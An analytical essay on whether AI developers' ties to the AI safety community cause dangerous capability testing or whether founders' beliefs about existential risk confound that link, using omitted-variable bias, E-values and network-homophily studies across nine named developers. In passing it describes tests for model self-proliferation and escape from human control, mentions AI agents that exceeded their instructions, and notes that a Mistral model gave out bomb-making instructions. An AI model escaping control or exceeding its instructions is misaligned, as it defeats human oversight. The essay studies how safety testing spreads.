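# Founders' beliefs about existential risk as a confounder in comparisons of AI developers' safety testing

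## Background: comparing developers with strong and weak ties to the AI safety community

Dangerous capability tests measure whether an AI model can do things that could cause mass harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, running a cyberattack or escaping human control. Some developers of large AI models run many of these tests and publish the results, while others publish none. Developers also differ in how close they are to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, non-profits and forums organised around catastrophic and existential risk from AI. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

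The main objection to concluding that close ties to the AI safety community lead a company to test is that its founders' beliefs could explain both the ties and the testing. A founder who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has little reason to befriend people who worry about it or to test for it. Such a company would lack both ties and tests, but the lack of ties would not be why it didn't test.

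### What a dangerous capability test involves

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, and distinguished them from alignment evaluations, which measure what it is inclined to do. They defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Their nine dangerous capabilities include finding and exploiting software flaws, acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of the computer system it runs on and earns the money to run copies of itself elsewhere. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough for extreme harm once someone misused it or its goals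 went wrong.

Testing at the time was fairly improvised. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes testers picking an unwanted behaviour and then trying to get the model to produce it, mostly by red-teaming, which means attacking the model as an adversary would.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety, includes a more recent and clearer example of how a test yields a usable answer. OpenAI wanted to know how much its GPT-5.5 model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Written instructions for laboratory work are often easy to find, and much of the difficulty lies in working out why a procedure has failed. So OpenAI tested the model on 52 laboratory protocols written by experts, with three questions on each, and compared its score with those of 12 people with PhDs.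 The 80th percentile score in that group was 36.4%, so the questions are hard even for specialists, and a model that scores higher does better on them than most of the group. Based on this and several other tests, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability on its own scale, below "Critical".

Testers also have to get around the model's refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still be able to. Anthropic therefore ran its biological tests on several versions of Claude Opus 4.7, including "helpful-only" ones without the training that makes the model decline harmful requests.

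Whether a test counts as a dangerous capability test depends partly on how the developer uses it. Anthropic used CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, to assess the risk from Claude Opus 4.7. The Chinese developer Z.ai also reported a CyberGym score for its GLM-5 model, but as a public benchmark of skill, and the Future of Life Institute did not accept it as risk assessment. That decision seems right, but it means that anyone who counts these tests also has to judge why developers ran them.

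The Future of Life Institute bases its assessments mainly on what developers publish, and it concentrates on publicly released models because developers disclose too little about the ones they use in-house. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that tests without disclosing it from one that doesn't test. When a developer is said to test more, this usually means that it publishes more tests, and ties to the AI safety community could affect how much a developer publishes without affecting how much it tests.

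### The community and its ties

The AI safety community has no formal membership, and people in it disagree on many questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the community's older organisations. Despite their differences, the interviewees counted "black box" evaluations, which examine a model from its outputs alone, among the research directions that most excited them.

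Community ties are a developer's links to this community through founders, funders, board members, staff, advisers or outside testers. The author list of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* is a small specimen. Of the 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others came from universities and non-profits, among them the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center. Meta had nobody on the list. (Neither did Mistral or xAI, but both were only months old.)

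That list complicates the comparison. The people who defined the test included employees of the companies that later ran it and outsiders who wanted those companies to run it. It is hard to tell from the list alone whether the community influenced the developers or the developers had hired some of its members before the paper was written.

### The comparison and what hangs on it

The argument under examination goes like this:

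1. Sort developers by their community ties. Some have many and others few.
2. See how much dangerous capability testing each developer does.
3. If the developers with many ties test more, conclude that the ties caused the testing.
4. If developers with many ties and developers with few test about equally, conclude that the ties did not matter.

Comparing developers with strong and weak ties to the AI safety community could help show whether past safety work changed what industry does. Funders and researchers have put money and careers into building ties with AI companies. A sceptic could argue that the companies would have tested anyway, because they want products that work and little government interference. The ties may also have done harm. Some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the community had made a mistake in supporting the leading companies, because the support fed a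 race between them. A large increase in testing because of the ties would help offset any harm from the race, whereas no increase would considerably strengthen the sceptic's case.

Which explanation is right also affects how to increase testing. Someone who thinks ties to the safety community lead companies to test more will try to place more safety researchers at the companies that test least. But if testing depends on founders' beliefs about existential risk, those companies would probably ignore the researchers or never hire them.

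The objection is that developers' ties to the safety community were not assigned at random. If a lottery in 2015 had sent safety researchers to half of the AI companies and kept them out of the other half, the two halves would have started out alike on average, and a later difference in testing would be good evidence that the researchers caused it. Instead, founders picked their own funders, staff and advisers, and safety researchers picked which companies they were willing to join. Because of this self-selection, companies with ties differed from the rest beforehand. The next best thing to a lottery is a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than the subjects' own choices decide who is exposed to a cause. A merger that put an indifferent team under a parent company full of safety researchers might come close to one. Without such evidence, step 3 is open to the reply that whatever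 led a company to choose its ties also led it to test.

A confounder is a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them move together. The most obvious candidate here is founder ideology, meaning what a developer's founders or controlling leaders believe about existential risk and about whether a developer should hold back because of it. A leader may think the danger is real and still conclude that his own company should build the technology first. But a leader who dismisses the danger has little motive to test for it. The Future of Life Institute argues that market forces are often enough to handle routine risks, while rare and enormous ones require deliberate foresight. If so, testing for existential risk depends more on leaders' convictions than most quality control does. Founder ideology could therefore affect both a developer's ties to the AI safety community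 and its safety testing, so comparisons need to rule it out.

Step 4 has a different weakness. Suppose the community invents a kind of test, persuades one friendly company to adopt it, and the other companies copy it. Because every company now uses the test, an analyst who follows step 4 would conclude that the community had no effect on a practice it started. This scenario is plausible given who wrote the 2023 definition.

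### Four readings of the same pattern

Suppose that developers with more ties do test more. At least four accounts would fit.

1. Ties cause testing. Safety researchers on the staff or the board argue for tests, know how to run them, and get their way.
2. Founder ideology causes both. A founder who takes extinction seriously hires safety researchers and would have ordered tests without them. A founder who scoffs does neither.
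3. Testing or commercial interest causes the ties and the beliefs, which is reverse causation. A company that has decided to test needs people who can do it, and many of those people belong to the community. A company that sells to cautious customers may also find that worry about AI suits it, while a company trying to catch up may find it convenient to call the worry a pretext.
4. Early community contact caused the ideology. The founder read the community's books or moved in its circles before starting a company, and came to believe in the danger there.

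Data from a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. It is especially hard to tell whether the community persuaded the founder or the founder's own ideology caused both the ties and the testing, because in each case a founder who believes in existential risk has the ties and orders the tests. Yet the two explanations give opposite answers about whether the community deserves credit for the testing. If the community persuaded the founder, it does. Ideology would then be a mediator, a factor through which a cause acts on an outcome, and comparing only founders with the same beliefs would hide part of the community's effect.

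Dates help distinguish between the accounts, as do cases in which one factor changes while the others stay the same, such as when a company's safety researchers leave but its founder remains. The accounts are also compatible, since a founder may hire safety researchers out of conviction, and they may then push the founder to do more testing than planned.

Three other factors influence testing across all four. The first is the law. California, for example, makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, while China, according to the Future of Life Institute, has no binding national rule on frontier risks. The second is distance from the frontier, since a weaker model has fewer dangerous skills to find. The third is open release of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a developer cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

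### The nine developers

A founder's beliefs shape a company only if the founder has power over it, so it matters who is in control. The nine developers that recur in this comparison are the ones that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026. It chose them by their models' ranking on a public leaderboard in April, by their continued investment, and by region, and it kept DeepSeek although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. As of late 2026 they stand as follows:

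- Anthropic makes Claude. Its seven co-founders hold a majority of votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the commercial company.
- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. It belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes.
- Meta makes the Muse models. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares with extra votes.
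- xAI makes Grok. Elon Musk controls it, since early 2026 by way of his rocket company SpaceX.
- Mistral, a French company, makes models of the same name. Its co-founders run it, with outside investors.
- DeepSeek, in China, belongs to the circle of companies around Liang Wenfeng, the hedge-fund manager who founded and controls it.
- Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its founders still lead it, now with public shareholders.
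- Alibaba makes the Qwen models through its cloud business. A partnership of its senior managers nominates most of the parent company's board.

Founder ideology is easiest to apply as an explanation where one person can make decisions alone, as at Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likened the voting rights of Anthropic's founders to Zuckerberg's and Musk's arrangements. The explanation is harder to apply at OpenAI, where EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, describes the Foundation as in control after a restructuring, although Outlook Business, in *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, puts its stake at only about 26%. On paper, then, the beliefs of the non-profit's board matter at OpenAI as well as those of Sam Altman, the co-founder who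 runs the company. Google DeepMind is also run by a co-founder, Demis Hassabis, but he answers to a parent company whose leaders have their own views.

Anthropic is a difficult case for separating founders' ideology from community ties. *Anthropic IPO*, in Financial Express, reports that a single special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of directors, and is planned to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields that include AI safety. These terms come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which went ahead in November 2026 according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author. The company has therefore created a community tie of sorts through the trust. The tie is loose at present,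 since the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

The nine developers are a small sample, and they are not independent. Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI, and Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. According to Zinner, Google, which owns one of the nine, bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares around the listing. Beliefs, staff and testing habits can spread through any of these ties, so a similarity between two developers may come from a single decision.

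## Theory: how founders' beliefs can make ties and testing move together

Writing out the four readings as causal chains is useful because most of them lead to different predictions about what happens when a founder leaves or a safety team resigns.

### Four causal chains

If ties cause testing, they do so through safety researchers. Testing should then rise after ties form and fall after they break, even if the founder stays and keeps the same beliefs. If two founders hold the same beliefs but only one has ties, the one with ties should test more.

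If founder ideology is a confounder, the founder's worry leads to ties and, separately, to testing. Equally worried founders should then test equally often whether or not they have ties. Testing should continue even if all the safety researchers resign, because the founder still wants it and can hire other people to do it. Testing should change when the founder's beliefs change or when somebody else takes control.

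Under reverse causation, a company's interests lead it first to test and then to form ties. The decision to test should therefore come before the ties, and leaders should change what they say when the company's commercial position changes. Sending the company another safety researcher would have little effect on its testing, because it had already decided to test.

In the longest chain, early contact with the community makes founders worried, and worry leads to both ties and tests. People who had early contact should therefore be more worried than similar people who didn't. But once the company is running, the predictions are the same as for a confounder. Equally worried founders should test equally often whatever their current ties, and testing should continue if the safety team resigns.

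### Two hundred imaginary developers

Founders' beliefs can create a gap in testing between developers with and without ties, even if ties have no effect. In a made-up example, 100 developers have founders who worry about existential risk and 100 have founders who don't. Developers in the first group form ties 80% of the time and test 80% of the time. Those in the second group do each 20% of the time. Within each group, developers with ties are just as likely to test as those without. Across both groups, 68% of developers with ties test, compared with 32% of those without.

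| Founder | Ties | Developers | Of these, developers that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Yes | 80 | 64 |
| Worried | No | 20 | 16 |
| Not worried | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| Not worried | No | 80 | 16 |

Of the 100 developers with ties, 68 test, compared with 32 of the 100 without. But worried founders test 80% of the time both with ties (64 of 80) and without them (16 of 20), and other founders test 20% of the time either way. An analyst who knew nothing about the founders would probably conclude, wrongly, that ties more than double the rate of testing.

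There is a standard formula for the size of this error, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, writes it as the product of two associations:

bias = γ × θ

Here γ is the association between the omitted factor and the outcome among cases with the same exposure, in this example developers with the same ties. θ measures how much the omitted factor differs between the exposed and unexposed groups. In the simplest case, according to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), θ is the difference between the two groups' averages of that factor.

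In the example, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because worry raises the chance of testing by 60 percentage points. θ is also 0.6, because 80% of the developers with ties have worried founders, compared with 20% of those without. Their product is 0.36, which is the whole gap between 68% and 32%.

Because the formula multiplies the two links, the bias shrinks quickly as they weaken. If worried founders formed ties 60% of the time and tested 60% of the time, and other founders did each 40% of the time, the bias would be 0.2 × 0.2, or only 4 percentage points. So the objection about founders' beliefs requires beliefs to strongly affect both ties and testing. Research on how much leaders matter in other industries bears on whether such strong effects are realistic.

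The formula also gives the direction of the error. Strezhnev notes that researchers often "sign the bias" informally, by working out whether each association is positive or negative. If both are positive, as in the example, the comparison makes ties look more effective than they are. The error would reverse if worried founders avoided the community out of distrust, while unworried ones recruited respectable safety advisers to improve their image. With the example's percentages swapped, 32 of the developers with ties would test, compared with 68 of those without, so ties would appear to reduce testing even if they had no effect.

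### How strong the confounder has to be

Nobody has good measurements of founders' beliefs, so nobody knows γ or θ. An analyst can still ask how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to produce the whole gap. Strezhnev recounts that Cornfield and colleagues did this for smoking in 1959, asking how strongly a hidden trait would have to be associated with both smoking and lung cancer to explain the link between them.

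VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned that question into a single number, the E-value. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The risk ratio in the example is 68/32 = 2.125, so the E-value is 2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125), or about 3.67. A hidden factor could explain away the whole gap if it multiplied the chance of testing by 3.67 and was also 3.67 times as common among developers with ties as among those without. If one of those links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For instance, a factor that tripled the chance of testing would have to be almost five times as common among developers with ties.

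Founders' worry in the example passes this test, since both of its links are fourfold. VanderWeele and Ding also give a formula, a × b / (a + b − 1), for the most that a hidden factor with links of sizes a and b could inflate a risk ratio. For two fourfold links, that is 16/7, or about 2.29, slightly more than the 2.125 that needs explaining. The actual inflation is smaller because the formula assumes the worst case, in which every developer with ties has a worried founder.

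Whether 3.67 is large depends on the subject. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed babies to die of respiratory infections. The E-value was 7.2, and they thought the evidence for a real effect was reasonably strong. They thought the evidence was much weaker for breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, where the E-value was only 1.8. They also note that twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in medical and social research, and that single factors that strongly affect both the exposure and the outcome are probably rarer still.

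By that standard, an E-value of 3.67 would look fairly reassuring to someone who thought ties worked, but ties in the example do nothing. A founder with a controlling vote is an unusual background factor because the same person can decide whom the company hires and what it tests. Fourfold links are easier to believe at a company like Meta or xAI than for, say, the effect of smoking on breastfeeding. So a fairly large E-value shouldn't settle whether ties work here.

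The small number of developers is another problem. VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for whichever end of the confidence interval is closer to no effect. Suppose three of four developers with ties test, and two of five without ties do. The risk ratio is 1.875, but a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 6.3. Because that interval includes 1, which means no difference, the second E-value is 1, the lowest possible. Chance alone could explain the gap, even if founders' beliefs played no part.

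Counting models instead of companies would make the sample look bigger, but a founder's beliefs at a given moment are the same for every model in development, so they can't explain why a company tested one model thoroughly and another hardly at all. Strezhnev shows that analysts who ignore this kind of grouping can underestimate how robust their results are, because they allow a group-level confounder to explain differences within groups. In a study of sea-level rise and attitudes to climate policy, only about a third of the unexplained variation in attitudes lay between counties. After he corrected for this, a hidden factor would have had to explain 12.7% of the remaining variation in both exposure and attitudes to eliminate the result, up from 7.4%. If an AI company's testing varies between models under the same founder, the variation needs some other explanation, such as a change in the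 law or in staff.

### Confounder or mediator

Adjusting for founders' beliefs, by comparing worried founders only with worried founders, gives an estimate of zero for the 200 developers. That is correct in the example, but the same table also fits a history in which zero is completely wrong.

Suppose that, years before any of the companies existed, 100 of the 200 future founders were chosen at random to meet the AI safety community. Of those who met it, 80 became worried about existential risk, as did 20 of those who didn't. Worried founders later test 80% of the time and the others 20%. If "ties" in the table now means this early contact, every number in the table stays the same. Of the founders with contact, 68 test, compared with 32 of those without.

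This time the community did cause the gap, since the coin toss made the two groups alike beforehand. Meeting the community led 36 more developers to test. An analyst who adjusted for beliefs would still find the same testing rates in both groups, 80% among the worried and 20% among the rest, and would conclude that the community had no effect. That conclusion would be wrong because belief is a mediator here, so adjusting for it removes the whole effect.

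No statistical test of the table can distinguish the two histories. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) states that mediation and confounding are "identical statistically" and that researchers can separate them only on conceptual grounds, which means knowing something about how the data came about.

Real histories are probably mixed. Suppose contact with the community also raises testing directly by 10 percentage points, whatever the founder believes. Then 78 of the 100 developers with contact test, against 32 of the others. The raw gap is 46 points, and adjusting for beliefs leaves 10. If all the worried founders would have been worried without the community, the effect of contact is 10 points. If the community caused the whole difference in worry, the effect is 46 points, and if it caused half the difference, the effect is 28. An analyst who can't tell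 which history is true could report 10 and 46 as the ends of a range, although reverse causation or copying between companies could put the true effect outside it.

Knowing when a founder formed a belief can help the analyst decide whether to adjust for it. A belief held before any contact with the community can't be a product of that contact, so the analyst should adjust for it. A belief acquired afterwards may be a product of the contact, and adjusting for it could remove the community's effect from the estimate. The same founder may hold both kinds of belief. For example, a founder mildly worried by science fiction might seek out the community for that reason and become much more worried there. The initial worry is then a confounder, and the increase is a mediator.

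Knowing whether a founder's worry about extinction came before or after contact with the community is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving them. The community didn't create a worry that came before the contact, but it may have created one that came after, unless the founder was already becoming worried. Beliefs are also hard to date, because a founder's first public statement about extinction may come years after the private conviction, or when a company needs to explain itself to regulators.

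### Similarity and influence in networks

Sociologists have had the same problem with friends for decades. Friends may behave alike because they influence each other or because people choose friends who resemble them, a tendency called homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a question parents ask, whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. He might also jump because the two became friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills makes both want to jump off bridges. Or both might jump because the bridge they are standing on is collapsing.

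Their proof that observers generally can't separate these cases is fairly simple, and it applies to companies too. Suppose developers A and B are close to each other, and that founders tend to associate with founders who share their level of worry, a tendency nobody has measured.

1. A's past testing is evidence about how worried A's founder is.
2. Because A and B are close, it is also evidence about how worried B's founder is.
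3. The worry of B's founder affects whether B tests.

So A's past testing predicts B's later testing even if nobody at B has ever paid attention to A. Controlling for B's own past testing doesn't remove this correlation, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether A influenced B, because the same records can arise with or without influence.

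Dates and the direction of a tie can mislead as well. Some researchers had argued that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, a stronger link from Joey to Ian than from Ian to Joey is a sign of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which friends were similar but nobody influenced anybody, and this imbalance still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs. By analogy, a founder who cites the community's writers but is never cited by them has not necessarily learned anything from them.

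The same problem applies to the founder-ideology explanation. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person a fixed trait, made people with the same trait more likely to be linked, and assigned everyone one of two choices at random. People then repeatedly copied a random neighbour. The trait had no effect on the choice, but after a few hundred steps it predicted the choice well, because people had copied neighbours who mostly shared their trait. In one run the association changed direction partway through. If AI companies mostly copy the testing habits of companies close to them, and companies cluster by their founders' views, founders' beliefs would predict testing without causing it. With only nine developers, a cluster of two or three that copied one another could produce the whole pattern.

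Shalizi and Thomas suggest that researchers could avoid this problem if they can measure either all the personal traits that affect the behaviour or all those that affect whom people associate with. For AI developers, the second is sometimes more realistic. Nobody can list all of a founder's reasons for testing, but a company may have taken an investor's money only because it was running out of cash, and people involved may remember that.

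*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) examines how large the error is in practice, using data on 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after Yahoo launched a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, in July 2007. The data cover which users exchanged messages, who took up the service and on which day, and 46 other characteristics of each user and their contacts, such as age, phone and reading habits.

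A study of Yahoo! Go tested whether having a friend who used it made people adopt it. Users with such a friend were nine times as likely to adopt it as users picked at random. The study then matched each of them with someone who had no such friend but, judging by the measured characteristics, had been equally likely to have one. The ratio fell to about three. Across the study's comparisons, random matching overstated influence by 300% to 700%. The study estimated that influence accounted for at most 49.8% of adoptions among users with adopter friends.

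In their results, the overstatement of influence was largest early on, because early adopters were unusually similar to one another. The founders who first took up dangerous capability testing may well have been similar in the same way. Friends also tended to adopt within two days of each other, and similarity explained a good part of that timing too. So if several AI developers start testing in the same year, that isn't strong evidence that one persuaded the others.

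Even the matched figure is an upper limit, since matching can't account for similarities that nobody recorded. Shalizi and Thomas criticize the study for this, and Aral and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. Aral and colleagues could mostly ignore reverse causation, since people rarely become friends because both use Yahoo! Go. Comparisons of AI developers can't ignore it, since companies do hire safety researchers because they have decided to test.

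A later study, *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), checked observational estimates against an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some stories about a friend sharing a link. The experiment measured how much seeing a friend's post made people share the same link. A simple comparison without the experiment overstated this effect by 320%. Adjusting for demographics barely reduced the error. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of it, and adding thousands of other past behaviours raised that to over 97%.

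Eckles and Bakshy warn that their results are less encouraging for rare or new behaviours, and dangerous capability testing is both. The closest substitute for past behaviour is probably how the same founder treated safety at an earlier company, if there was one. A founder's nationality, age or training is likely to be about as useful as the demographic details were on Facebook.

People with ties to each other often live under the same conditions, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a second, nearly ubiquitous confounder alongside similarity. Developers in California, for example, share a state law on catastrophic risk and a pool of safety researchers, and either could lead them to test more.

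Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem with a natural experiment. *Exercise contagion in a global social network* (Aral and Nicolaides, 2017) used the weather. If rain in one city keeps a runner at home and a friend in a dry city then also runs less, similarity between them can't be the reason, because neither chose the rain. The study covered about 1.1 million runners and found that exercise is contagious, so influence can remain after correcting for similarity. The equivalent for AI would be an event that cut or created a developer's ties for reasons unrelated to its founder's views, such as a funder's bankruptcy.

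### Which way the errors run

Some of these errors make ties look more effective than they are. Worried founders might have tested anyway, companies may hire safety researchers because they have already decided to test, and ties may lead a developer to publish tests it was already running. Other errors make the community look less effective than it is, such as adjusting for beliefs that the community itself produced, or ignoring that developers without ties may copy those that have them.

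Copying, or spillover, can make the community's effect on testing look much smaller than it is. Suppose 20% of developers would test without the community. Ties raise the rate to 80% among 100 developers, and another 100 without ties copy them and reach 60%. The 20-point gap between the groups suggests that the community led 20 more developers to test. It actually led 100 more to test, 60 with ties and 40 without.

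This limits what anyone can learn from a developer that tests without ties to the community, although such a developer does show that a company can test without ties of its own. How to interpret the case then depends largely on the founder's beliefs. In the first example, 32 developers test without ties, and half of them have worried founders, compared with a fifth of all developers without ties. A worried founder who tests without ties is what the founder-ideology explanation predicts. A founder who dismisses existential risk and tests anyway is evidence against that explanation, and also against the idea that ties are necessary. Something else must have led that founder to test, perhaps the law, customers or competitors.

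But whatever led an untied developer to test may itself trace back to the community. The developer may be using a test that safety researchers designed, obeying a law that they argued for, or employing an engineer who learned to run the tests at a company with many safety researchers. An untied developer is therefore much better evidence if it tested before the developers with ties published their methods, or if it uses its own method. Spillover is less of a problem for a developer with strong ties that doesn't test, because copying can't explain why it doesn't.

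## Leaders' public statements: what they show about belief

Analysts mostly have to infer a founder's beliefs from public statements. Some of these statements date from before the founder had an AI company to protect. The recent ones come from people with billions of dollars at stake, who may have reasons to sound more or less worried than they are.

### The record for the nine developers

The Future of Life Institute collects leaders' statements about extreme risks when it grades AI companies. The table combines statements from the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of those grades with older quotations that the journalist Garrison Lovely compiled in his newsletter, Obsolete. The categories are a rough judgement on each leader's whole record. Another reader might count Altman as a warner or Zuckerberg as mixed.

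| Category | Leader | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023: 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. 2026: humanity may be too immature for the power it is about to get |
| Warning | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2023: the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. 2025: deception by AI is "incredibly dangerous" |
| Warning | Elon Musk, xAI | 2014: AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat". 2026: it "could kill us all" |
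| Warning | Zhang Peng, Z.ai | 2025: signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now |
| Mixed | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. 2025: living through its arrival will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| Mixed | Sundar Pichai, Google | 2023: humanity could lose control of the technology. 2025: "The biggest risk could be missing out" |
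| Silent | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Rarely speaks in public |
| Silent | Alibaba's leaders | Rarely discuss the subject |
| Dismissive | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. 2024: deception by AI is a longer-term, theoretical risk |
| Dismissive | Arthur Mensch, Mistral | 2024: existential risk is "ill defined". 2026: warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics" |

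Zuckerberg and Mensch dismiss different claims about existential risk. In April 2024 Zuckerberg said that nothing his company or its rivals were working on for the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk, which is a claim about timing. He also said that he worried about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI, and that it made sense for people to focus on biological weapons. Someone with those views has a reason to test models for biological capabilities even if he does not expect an AI takeover.

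Mensch's doubts go further. He told Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* (2024), that existential risk "has little scientific evidence" and that evidence was also lacking that language models could help people make biological weapons. Generating text, he said, "is never an enabler of very harmful behavior". In 2023, after Mistral's first model gave detailed bomb-making instructions, he told an audience that this "was not a mistake" and compared models to a programming language, which people can also use to write malicious software, Sifted reported. A founder who holds these views has little reason to test for misuse or takeover, unless he wants to check whether the evidence exists.

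Mensch now seems to take very powerful AI seriously, but he still doesn't think anyone will lose control of it. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, an article that first ran in April 2024, reports that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most things as well as people. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, adding that he was an atheist. By May 2026, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*, he was arguing that Europe had to develop AGI and superintelligence for its own security, and his co-founder Guillaume Lample expected one or the other very soon. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports an October interview in which Mensch described AI as software that its operators can switch off, and blamed poor design and supervision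 for recent cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions.

In his fullest warning, the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI could help people make biological weapons, escape human control and put millions out of work. The Future of Life Institute reads him as giving roughly a 25% probability to catastrophic outcomes. But it also points out that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding promises in its safety policy with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't commit to following alone.

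Leaders' public statements usually show whether they think the danger is real, but less often whether they think a developer should hold back because of it. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would probably end the world but that people would build "great companies" first. Google's co-founder Larry Page is a more extreme case. According to Lovely's sources, he thinks AI could kill everyone and has privately called efforts to prevent this "sentimental nonsense". If the sources are right, Page sees no reason for restraint, so his belief in the danger wouldn't lead him to order a safety test.

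### Signatures

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute lists signatories at four of the nine developers:

- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, all co-founders.
- OpenAI: Altman, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo.
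- Google DeepMind: Hassabis, co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.
- xAI: co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

Musk isn't on the list, although he had been calling AI an existential threat for nine years. An analyst who used signatures to measure founders' beliefs would classify xAI correctly only because two co-founders, who don't control the company, signed. No one from Mistral or Meta signed, which fits what their leaders say, but Musk's case shows that a missing signature is weak evidence of disbelief.

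Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, signed a stronger statement in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and also counts endorsement of it towards a company's grade.

Both statements came from inside the AI safety community, so a signature partly reflects belief and partly reflects contact with the people who collected signatures. A worried founder whom nobody asked to sign wouldn't appear, while a mildly worried one with friends in the community might. If analysts adjust for signatures to remove the influence of belief, they also remove some of the influence of ties to that community. An interview with an ordinary journalist is probably better evidence of a founder's beliefs than a signature.

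### Whose view counts, and what silence means

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Pichai, the head of its parent company, differ in what they say publicly about AI's future. Hassabis has said that it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be. Pichai told an American television interviewer in 2023 that humanity could lose control of the technology, but has since stressed benefits, the digital divide and changes to jobs. In 2025 he praised the potential of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, to speed up creative work. Google co-founder Sergey Brin doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about existential risk, according to Lovely. Google DeepMind's leadership could therefore be classed as worried, optimistic, silent or reportedly unconcerned, depending on whose beliefs count.

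Hassabis's views probably matter most for daily decisions about tests, while his superiors' views matter more for expensive decisions, such as delaying a product. Google DeepMind would then count as worried about existential risk for the first kind of decision and less worried for the second, so an analyst who puts it in a single category should say which kind the category covers.

The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling worries about existential risk "complete B.S." and saying that people should first have a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. It also quoted Nick Clegg, the president of global affairs, comparing the discussion to a "moral panic". LeCun left in November 2025, and the next edition dropped his statement. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang, who now leads its AI work,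 co-wrote a paper warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons. Anyone reading only the index's sheets on Meta would think the company had become more worried, although Mark Zuckerberg controlled it throughout.

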